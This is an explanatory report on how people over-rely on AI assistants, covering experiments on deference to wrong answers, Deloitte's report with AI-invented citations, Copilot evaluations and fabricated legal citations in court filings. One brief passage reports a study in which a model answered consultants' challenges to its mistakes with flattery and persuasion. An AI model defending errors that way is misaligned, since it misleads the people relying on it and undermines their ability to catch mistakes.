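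The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answers wrongly almost every time, so that an experimenter can't mistake deference to the model for sound judgment. Because of this choice, the results don't estimate how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use. All the stronger models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, failed on the question about which vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often got the other questions right.

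In an experiment with 310 people, participants who had no AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could choose to consult one declined 3%.

In the last experiment, with 853 participants, the AI's answer appeared automatically. For half of them, a correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one lost ten cents, and declining cost nothing.

| | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
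| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Under the payment rule, the last row works out to a loss of about 39 cents per person over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people who had no AI. Participants who saw the AI's answers also gave fewer correct answers than those who didn't, so the advice led some people to miss questions they would have got right without it.

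People's confidence rose when it should have fallen. In an earlier experiment in the series, people with neither AI nor money at stake rated their confidence at an average of 30 out of 100, while those who could consult the AI rated theirs at 76.

Showing the AI's answer automatically made little difference compared with offering it on request. In the experiment before the last one, participants could choose whether to consult the AI, and the share who declined fell almost as far, from 32% to 2% without money at stake. They asked for advice on more than five of the six questions, so an automatic answer could have reached few additional people. It may reach many more outside a laboratory, because people who type a query into a search engine haven't decided to consult an AI but get an automatic summary anyway.

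Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether people become equally unwilling to say "I don't know" when the AI's advice is usually correct. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, a fall in "I don't know" answers would mostly have been good news. They also didn't test any safeguards, so the experiments offer no evidence on whether uncertainty labels or source links would have helped, as IBM Think pointed out in an article based on an interview with Capraro.

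### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT that was right about half the time. It had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, along with a short rationale.

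In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. Those without AI solved 46% of them, while those with access to an AI assistant solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Those two figures average 51%, so access to an assistant that was wrong half the time still raised the overall score. People with access were also more confident (77% against 65%). Among those who opened the chat and got a wrong answer, 80% adopted it.

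Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, or adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where someone delegates part of a task but keeps thinking. The distinction is reasonable, but the experiments didn't observe anyone's thinking. The researchers counted a response as surrender if the person followed a wrong answer, and as offloading if the person overrode it and got the puzzle right. Some people who followed a wrong answer would have given it anyway, since unaided people missed more than half the puzzles. The fall from 46% to 32% therefore measures the harm better than the 80% does.

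The other two experiments changed the conditions. A 30-second limit per puzzle hurt performance both with and without AI. Among participants who used the chat at least twice, accuracy on puzzles where the AI was wrong fell from 20% to 12%.

Rewards and feedback together made people better at judging when to follow the chat. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode 42% of the chat's wrong answers, while people without rewards or feedback overrode 20%. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92% of the time against 88%, so they weren't simply more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effects of rewards and feedback, which matters in practice because employers can reward accuracy but can rarely tell staff within seconds whether a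 paragraph was correct.

### Warnings, and the experience of errors

A notice that AI can make mistakes is the easiest safeguard to add. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) showed such a notice to 200 people as they planned events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants could ask for an AI-written plan, from which the researchers had removed a key step, and the most complete plan for each event won $10. Those who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but missed key information. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or no advice. Seeing the advice raised participants' confidence in both the AI and themselves.

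Every group in the first experiment had the notice, so the results can show only that it wasn't enough, not that it had no effect. It's also hard for a warning to help people notice an omission.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had better results with a different kind of error. Their participants classified pictures of fictional tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether they had more dark or light cells. They classified 60 samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes, then 25 on their own, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

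- In the first experiment (175 people), some participants learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some nothing about its accuracy. The figure for errors did more than the equivalent figure for accuracy to stop people following wrong suggestions and acquiring the bias.
- In the second (198 people), a general warning about errors and bias in AI also reduced the bias that people acquired.
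- In the third (243 people), the warning gave some protection, but people with AI help still made more errors than people who classified the samples alone.

Earlier studies that Vicente and Matute cite found no difference between the two ways of presenting the figure, so the advantage of emphasising errors is not yet well established. The warnings probably worked as well as they did because anyone who doubted the AI could compare the dark and light cells in the picture. The participants who planned a camping trip had nothing to check the AI's plan against and would have had to think of the missing step themselves.

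More specific warnings can also make people warier. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared a generic disclaimer with four other ways of communicating risk to people looking for health information. Those who saw the fuller messages were generally less comfortable relying on a language model instead of a traditional search, especially for answers to medical questions. However, a mechanistic explanation had no significant effect on trust or on people's confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on the model. For emotional companionship, participants preferred the language model whichever message they saw. Because the comparison concerns how people feel about relying on AI, it doesn't show whether they would catch more errors or only reject more correct answers.

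People also learn from mistakes they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new task that would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The rules made it in their interest to answer honestly.

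On average, people bid 27 cents after seeing one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about the expected payment, would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell by 6 cents, while the error rates alone would have justified a fall of 20. This benchmark is rough because participants had to write their own prompts for the new tasks and may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool.

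The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people from using the tool more than failures on hard ones, since a tool that fails at a simple task seems harder to predict. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, and the difference was not statistically significant. Mistakes on simple requests may therefore do less to make users cautious than designers would hope. The experiment also made every failure obvious, whereas users can't learn from errors they don't notice, which is one reason hidden errors can persist.

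### From the public to professionals

The influence of explanations probably extends at least to people in training. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having none. After a misleading explanation, the students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. An experienced specialist should recognise more of these explanations as misleading, and Kim and colleagues accept that their results may not hold for people who already know the subject. But professionals also use assistants for questions outside their specialty, where they know less.

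The reasoning about sources should also hold for other readers, because any reader has to open the source, and the source has to reveal the error. The rate at which people open sources will differ, though. Participants in the experiment earned $3.75 for about 15 minutes' work and lost nothing by being wrong. A lawyer who cites a false case can face sanctions, but may also have many citations to check in little time.

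Expertise helps professionals notice omissions when they know what a complete answer should contain, as an experienced event planner would notice the missing step. It helps much less when the missing item is a fact about a particular client.

The fall from 44% to 3% is best treated as a finding about lay people. It comes from film trivia, with no money at stake and an AI that was almost always wrong. A physician who doesn't know can order a test or refer the patient, and has a reputation to protect. Rewards for accuracy made participants more willing to decline, which suggests that the effect would be smaller at work. But most of the effect remained with the small sums on offer, and nobody has yet shown what happens when a career is at stake.

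The results on time pressure and feedback are less encouraging for professionals. Many of them work under time pressure, which made people in Shaw and Nave's experiment less accurate, and few find out straight away that they have accepted a mistake. The evidence for warnings also comes from lay participants, who saw 85 pictures each in Vicente and Matute's experiments. It doesn't show whether a warning still works for an office worker who may see it under every answer for a year.

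## Office assistants: finished-looking reports, summaries and spreadsheets

Office workers use assistants to produce documents for other people, such as meeting minutes, client reports and tables of figures. Microsoft 365 Copilot does this inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Headings, footnotes and neat columns used to take time, so they were a rough sign that a person had worked on the content. An assistant adds them in seconds whether the content is right or wrong, and each format hides a different kind of mistake.

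Readers can't tell from a summary alone what it has left out. It may omit a whole topic, or it may report that the board approved a purchase but not that the lawyers had to agree first. Clinical notes written by AI have the same weakness, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. An hour of speech is roughly 9,000 words, which take more than half an hour to read, so checking a summary against the transcript uses up most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

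Facts and guesses look the same in a finished report. If an assistant has an article's author and journal but makes up the title, the footnote still looks like a correct one.

A spreadsheet cell shows a result but not how it was calculated. Suppose a manager asks an assistant for the average time taken to close ten cases. Only eight have a recorded time, and those times total 240 days. The average is 30 days if the assistant skips the two blank cases and 24 if it counts them as zero. Either number looks plausible. The manager can click on the cell to check the calculation if the assistant entered a formula, but not if it pasted in only the number.

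### Do people check finished work less?

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in January 2026. AI classifiers checked each conversation for 11 user behaviours, such as stating a goal or verifying a fact. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced a document, code, an interactive tool or something similar. The table compares these with the other 8,621.

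| What users did | Difference when Claude produced a document, code or tool |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

Users gave more detailed instructions but did less visible checking of the result. The differences in checking were fairly small. Users pointed out missing context in about five fewer conversations out of every 100.

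They are also only correlations, because nobody assigned users at random to receive a finished document or a plain reply. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no questions, but it offers two other explanations. Someone designing a web page may care more about its appearance than about facts. Users may also check the result where Anthropic can't see them, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Recalculating a spreadsheet column would also leave no sign in the conversation.

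Another of Anthropic's results makes the drop more surprising. Users who refined Claude's work over several turns were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning and four times as likely to identify missing context. People refined documents and code more often than other replies, so we would expect them to question these more too. Something about these tasks or outputs seems to discourage visible checking, though it may not be the polish.

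The index doesn't record whether Claude's output was wrong, so it measures checking rather than overreliance. Some of the checks people skipped might have caught few errors anyway. Kim and colleagues found that people who asked ChatGPT follow-up questions nearly always kept the same answer. In a Harvard study described by Axios, a model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques when consultants challenged its mistakes.

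In Welzel and Vincent's *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote about a short story, sometimes with AI help. They reused more of the AI's text when it was a full written answer than when it was an outline. But the answer and the outline belonged to different tasks, and neither contained errors, so the experiment can't show whether a finished format makes people miss mistakes. A better test would use the same flawed content for two groups. One group would get a finished document and the other rough notes, and the researchers would count how many people in each group caught the errors.

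### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the department's system for penalising benefit recipients who don't meet obligations such as looking for work. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

On 22 August, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked the department about errors that a welfare academic had found. Fortune (2025) identifies Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, as the person who alerted the media. The journalist's message, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released, listed these problems:

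- The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, as Crawford confirmed. One of them appeared on at least five pages, and also in Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), a shorter document that accompanied the report.
- An article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not appear to exist either.
- A real article by Terry Carney had the wrong title, and the journalist thought it argued against the point that Deloitte used it to support.

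Five days later the journalist wrote again, this time about a court case. Deloitte had attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's orders, but the orders contained neither the sentences nor any paragraphs with those numbers. The case number in the footnote belonged to an unrelated migration case.

On page 12 of the report, footnote 13 cites a real book by John Braithwaite, and footnote 14 cites the Adams article, which was invented. Both footnotes give an author, a title, a year and page numbers, and readers could not tell from the page alone which source was real.

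The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had checked the footnotes before publication. Emails it released include a list of 12 problems that an official sent to Deloitte on 1 July. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. The invented books and the Adams article had no links, so a search for broken links could not find them.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance released. At the end of the project, its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, for what it considered publishing tasks. The team entered its source list and draft citations and asked the AI to complete the citations in a set style. It also asked the AI to shorten an existing summary of the court case. Asking it to complete the citations was probably risky, because a language model can fill in a missing title or page number with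 a plausible but wrong one that fits the style guide as well as the correct one would. Deloitte's staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

The report's next readers had even less reason to be suspicious. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. In September the department complained that Deloitte still hadn't told it that AI had caused the errors.

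Checking whether the report's sources existed would have taken less than five hours at two minutes for each of its roughly 140 footnotes, or perhaps a day allowing for footnotes with several sources. A tool that highlighted every detail it had added would have shortened the job further. The errors cost Deloitte the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587, about 22% of the contract.

Deloitte says the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since much of the review concerned the department's own code and policies. But readers need footnotes to check an argument, and several of these did not lead to a source. In an apology letter in October, Deloitte accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

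Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review of the references before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected version of the report on 3 October 2025. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) now carries a notice that a version with further corrections replaced that one in February 2026.

### What Copilot's users noticed

An outside expert exposed the Deloitte errors. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) provides evidence about ordinary users. The department gave staff 1,000 Copilot licences for the last three months of 2024 and asked them to keep a one-week diary of their use. In the 300 diaries it analysed, 22% of people reported encountering false or misleading information presented as fact, 43% reported encountering none, and 11% were unsure. Most of the others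 left the question blank.

The 22% doesn't measure how often people catch false information, because nobody knows how many received some without noticing. If 30% of respondents had received some, nearly three-quarters of them noticed it, but if 80% had, only about a quarter did. The 43% who reported no falsehoods may have used Copilot for tasks that rarely go wrong, such as improving the tone of an email, or may have missed the errors.

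Staff also compared how long they spent checking work with and without Copilot. The most common use was transcribing or summarising a meeting (234 of the 1,424 recorded tasks), and in 48% of those cases staff spent less time checking when they used Copilot. This may be harmless, since someone who was at the meeting can often tell quickly whether the summary is right. Less checking is more worrying when the reader was absent or could not follow everything. One user with a hearing disability could relax more in meetings because Copilot made it easy to look up what had been said. But people who depend on a summary this way are also the least able to notice what it leaves out.

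Diaries depend on people's own estimates, so the evaluators also watched a few staff do four tasks and scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 | 21 |
| PowerPoint slides | 1.5 | 5 | 11 | 19 |
| Summarising reports | 4 | 2.5 | 13 | 42 |
| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

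Copilot users summarised reports much faster and more accurately than their colleagues, but their Excel analysis was slower and less accurate. In their diaries, however, users estimated that Copilot saved them more than half an hour per data analysis task on average, and they were satisfied with it at least 74% of the time. If the observed results are typical, many users were satisfied with slower, less accurate analysis.

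These results may not be typical, because only six people with Copilot and five without it took part, and one weak Excel user could account for much of the gap. The models behind Copilot have also improved greatly since 2024. Still, the diaries differed from the observations, which is a good reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys to find errors in spreadsheets.

### Questions about the plan

Some assistants show their plan, a list of proposed steps, along with the draft they write from it. Users should be able to spot a misunderstanding more easily in six short steps than in several pages of text, but they may accept the plan as readily as the draft.

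In an experiment with 214 people from the UK and the US, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether cognitive forcing functions help. Participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. A plan for analysing product reviews had a wrong step, a plan for rewriting city council minutes lacked an essential step, and a plan for summarising a news article had irrelevant steps. Participants gave a first opinion of the work, then did one of the following before giving their final judgement.

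| Group | What participants had to do | People |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed | 45 |
| What-if | Choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed | 50 |
| Both | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question | 59 |
| Control | Click "Proceed" | 60 |

The researchers counted a response as overreliance if the participant's written feedback accepted flawed work. The overreliance rate was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The difference between these two groups was the only statistically significant one, and it was modest (an effect size of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1). Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

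Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. It did better than the what-if question, but the evidence is inconclusive on whether it did better than no question at all, which is the comparison that matters most to a product team.

In the paper's second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had the least accurate feedback of the four, significantly worse than the control group. This reverses the unadjusted ranking of the groups, and the comparison between tasks with and without errors is reversed too. One possible explanation is that the statistical model predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, in which case the assumptions group did give more accurate feedback than the control group. That is only a guess, and a company would be wise to run its own test before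 adding the assumptions question to a product.

Participants' opinions did not match what worked. They rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but the group that answered both did not show significantly less overreliance than any other group.

Both questions are also about steps already in the plan, so they don't directly help people find a missing step. Ghosh and colleagues did not set out to compare types of error, so it is unclear whether either question helps people notice omissions. Asking "What should this plan include that it doesn't?" would address omissions more directly. Participants could earn a bonus for good feedback, so results at work might be worse.

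### The three risk factors for an office assistant

A product team that applied Microsoft's framework to an office assistant could fill in the three risk factors like this.

| Risk factor | Summary | Report with sources | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI mistakes** | A missing decision, objection or condition, in a text that looks complete | Invented details among real ones, all in the same format | A plausible figure from the wrong rows or method |
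| **Impact** | Absent colleagues act on an incomplete account | Clients pay for the report and other people cite it | The error spreads to every cell that uses the figure |
| **User characteristics** | Risk is highest for people who missed the meeting or haven't read the document | Risk is highest for reviewers who don't know the field or lack time | Risk is highest for people who can't read the formula |

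The framework also asks how often each mistake occurs, which the UK survey can't show, so the team would have to measure that itself.

Under user characteristics, the team should also find out whether anyone at the customer's office looks for errors. According to Axios, a March 2026 paper found that service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content did so mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

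Summaries probably deserve the highest rating of the three when the reader has not seen the original, even though Copilot users scored well on them in the UK tests.

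## Legal research assistants: citations that are false or misdescribed

Law has the best public record of false references because opposing parties have a reason to check them and judges publish their findings. Lawyers support their arguments with earlier court decisions, which they cite in a fixed format. For example, "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 in volume 995 of a series of US appeals court decisions. The Straits Times reported that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects AI errors in court documents, told AFP that this format makes fake citations easy to generate.

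Lawyers also had little reason to suspect a well-formed citation. In *How a custody fight over an old dog…*, law professor Eugene Volokh told the Los Angeles Times that lawyers used to expect their opponents to spin a case but almost never to cite one that didn't exist.

### Three errors and how to catch them

A case that does not exist is the easiest error to catch. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York lawsuit, two lawyers relied on at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching a legal database, provided they look up the name and number together. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The number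 belongs to a real decision with a different name, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*.

False quotations from real cases take longer to find. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces one from a court filing that cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but quotes a sentence that isn't in the opinion. To catch this, the lawyer has to open the opinion and search for the exact words.

The hardest of the three to catch is a real case that does not support the claim. Liu and colleagues describe a lawyer who cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what someone suing for defamation must prove, though the decision doesn't address that point. A keyword search may even reassure the lawyer, since the case is about defamation. The lawyer has to read the relevant pages and understand what the court decided. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds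 that whether a case supports a claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the lawsuit, so an accurate summary of a decision can still be useless in another state.

| Error | What the lawyer has to do | What a working link proves |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the name and number together | The case exists, if the name matches |
| The quotation is false | Search the opinion for the exact words | Nothing about the quotation |
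| The case does not support the claim | Read the relevant pages and check that the decision applies | Nothing about the claim |

A link saves the lawyer from searching a database for the opinion, but the opinion can run to dozens of pages. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people often needed the sources only to check a single fact.

A research tool can also miss an important case, and the lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the research, as Williams (2026) notes in *From Process to Evidence*.

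### What the Charlotin database counts

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 and 2,022 on 5 September. By 10 October it had reached 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

Charlotin thinks the numbers have levelled off. The totals are consistent with this, since the database grew by about 5.1 decisions a day between May and September and 4.6 a day after that. But these rates are based on when decisions were added to the database, not when the errors were made, and any levelling is recent. The database recorded 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

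In October, Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries in the database, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October.

The database sorts errors into three types, and one filing can contain all three. Its entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. LawDistrict, a legal website, separately analysed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations.

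These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI, or how many errors went unnoticed. Volokh believes there may be thousands of undetected cases. The mix of errors is also misleading, because errors that are easier to catch are more likely to appear in the data. If courts and opponents caught half of all fabricated cases but only a tenth of the misrepresented ones, LawDistrict's 53 to 26 would mean 106 fabricated cases for every 260 misrepresented ones. Fabrication would look twice as common as misrepresentation when it was actually less common.

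Only 116 of the database's 587 US entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction, and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Courts often punish lawyers more for concealing a mistake than for making it. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify an AI-drafted brief and for not being forthcoming about it. The court added that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been forthcoming.

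### Three incidents

The Louisiana lawyer from the first section, who asked a chatbot to correct fabricated quotations and filed the result without reading it, was representing a client suing the retailer Lowe's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the order, in which Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found it "difficult to fathom" that the lawyer then trusted Claude to fix the brief. On 18 May 2026, Edwards fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

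The lawyer's process included a check by the law clerk, who caught fabricated quotations in the first draft. That should have made the lawyer more suspicious of the second draft, but he believed it was accurate. A tool that exported only quotations it had matched to the text of the opinion might have stopped the new errors.

In the California case, two former partners were disputing custody of a Labrador. A friend sent one of them a Reddit article about pet custody that cited a 1984 decision, *Marriage of Twigg*. She passed the article on to her lawyer, who cited *Twigg* in a court filing along with *Marriage of Teegarden*. *Twigg* doesn't exist, and *Teegarden* is a real decision that has nothing to do with the dispute. The lawyer also gave the wrong year for *Teegarden*.

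The opposing lawyer didn't notice and repeated both citations in a reply and in a draft order, which the family court judge signed. He raised the problem only on appeal. The first lawyer then insisted that *Twigg* was genuine, supplied three more false citations for it and mocked her opponent for failing to find the case. She eventually conceded that the fictitious citations "may have" come from AI tools. The appeals court fined her $5,000 but left the ruling in place, partly because the other side hadn't checked the citations either.

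It is unclear whether AI invented the *Twigg* citation in the Reddit article. But the opposing lawyer and the judge read the citation in a lawyer's brief, so they could not have seen any warning or uncertainty signal in a chatbot. Birmingham's safety advisory group could not have seen one about the West Ham match either.

Judges can introduce errors as well as miss them. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took a case away from a Mississippi federal judge who had issued an order, drafted by a law clerk using AI, that cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented legislation, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

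The third incident occurred in a copyright lawsuit that music publishers brought against Anthropic. An expert witness for Anthropic cited an academic journal article. In May 2025 the company's lawyers told the court that one of them had given Claude a link to the article and asked it to format the citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors, and the law firm's manual check missed the errors.

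Here the lawyers had started with a real source, as Deloitte's consultants had with some of theirs, and the AI introduced the error while tidying up the footnote. Anyone who clicked the link would have reached the right article, which might have reassured them. To notice the error, they had to compare the article's title with the one in the footnote.

### Do specialised tools solve the problem?

General-purpose chatbots still invent cases. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early models were false, compared with 1.23% from a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.57% from GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known, so each citation was harder to check.

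Legal publishers sell research assistants that retrieve cases from their own databases before answering. According to an early version of the Stanford study *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, LexisNexis once advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". That claim could be true of the links even if the answers were wrong, because a linked case can be real but irrelevant.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) reports the first preregistered test of AI legal research assistants. The products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, which was better than GPT-4 on its own but well short of what the companies advertised. In the 2024 version of the paper, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately and Westlaw's assistant 42%. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the publishers' current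 assistants, Protégé and CoCounsel, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes.

Later results depend heavily on the task. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI gave 200 US legal research questions to three specialised tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. The AI products scored 79% to 81% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%, according to LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). These scores are a good reason for lawyers to use such tools, but they don't show whether lawyers notice the remaining mistakes. The results also omit the market leaders. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its scores private.

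In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested tools from the two biggest legal publishers on a harder task. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states have particular rules on unemployment benefits, and compared the answers with a list compiled by government lawyers. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and the Lexis+ tool 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%.

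Westlaw's tool too often reported that a state had a rule when it didn't. When asked which states can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it wrongly included 20, in some cases because it had misread laws about child support. A lawyer who followed those citations would find a real statute about deductions from benefits and might check no further. Lexis+ made the opposite error, finding only 29% of the rules on the government's list, and a reader would see no sign of the states it had left out. When the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, Lexis+ changed 12 of 24 answers.

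Westlaw's interface was part of the problem. It accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that came with each question. The government's list was also incomplete. A research tool called STARA found 135 provisions the lawyers had missed, so the commercial tools' true scores may differ somewhat from those above.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), the newest evaluation, covers eight systems built by researchers, not commercial products. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The best system overall used GPT-5. When it answered questions about EU data protection law, only 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but its answers averaged about 18 claims each, and one answer in five contained an unsupported claim. Half of those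 answers contained just one. To be sure of catching it, a lawyer would have to check all of the roughly 18 claims in every answer, and would find nothing wrong in four answers out of five.

### Can software check the citations?

For both software and lawyers, a citation to an unrelated case is easier to catch than a citation to the wrong page of the right case. Verma altered real citations and asked 14 model configurations whether each cited source supported the claim. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the citation pointed to an unrelated case. When it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. They tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic, as a hurried lawyer would.

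Models that caught more errors also flagged more correct citations. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages (61%) but flagged 35% of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong pages and flagged 4% of the correct citations. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and let it investigate each citation in several steps. It caught 95% of altered quotations, 83% of misdescribed cases and 53% of wrong page numbers. But about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, even though the researchers had planted errors in half of the excerpts. Ordinary briefs contain fewer errors, so an even larger share of the warnings would probably be false.

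Some of these failures come from limited access to case law, not from the models. The free database that the researchers used lacks some decisions and many page numbers, which only commercial publishers provide. Someone without a lawyer or a subscription may also search for a genuine case and find nothing. In Canada, a free database covers the courts of every jurisdiction, so one tribunal could reasonably expect people to run "a simple search".

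### Did the lawyers simply fail to check?

A critic of the design explanation could say that most of these lawyers skipped an easy check, and judges often agree. In a New York case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, the court held that checking any of the fabricated citations by hand would have exposed it instantly. Experience and office rules didn't prevent the problem. According to the National Law Review, a US prosecutor with 30 years' experience resigned in March 2026 over an AI-drafted brief. The court in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) publicly reprimanded him for filing it without verifying the contents. Williams cites a firm where a lawyer filed invented material despite a written policy requiring verification.

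The cost-benefit account supports the critic on invented cases. Suppose a chatbot gets 6.57% of its citations wrong, as GPT-5.1 did, and a court catches one in ten of these and fines the lawyer $3,000. Looking up a citation saves the lawyer about $20 in fines on average. A one-minute lookup costs $5 if the lawyer charges $300 an hour. The check is worthwhile even for a selfish lawyer, so those who skip it are probably underestimating the risk or too rushed to think about it. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reported that a lawyer who filed made-up quotations from Claude in a case about federal layoffs blamed "tight time constraints".

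The same calculation gives a different result for misdescribed cases. Suppose 5% of citations misdescribe a real case, reading the relevant pages takes 20 minutes, and a careful reader would spot four in five of the errors. With the same fine and the same chance of getting caught, the check saves $12 on average and costs $100. The fine alone gives the lawyer no reason to read the case, although professional duty, reputation and the client's interests do. These numbers are invented, but the check would still cost more than it saves with quite different ones. A tool that displayed the supporting passage next to each claim could cut the reading time to two or three minutes.

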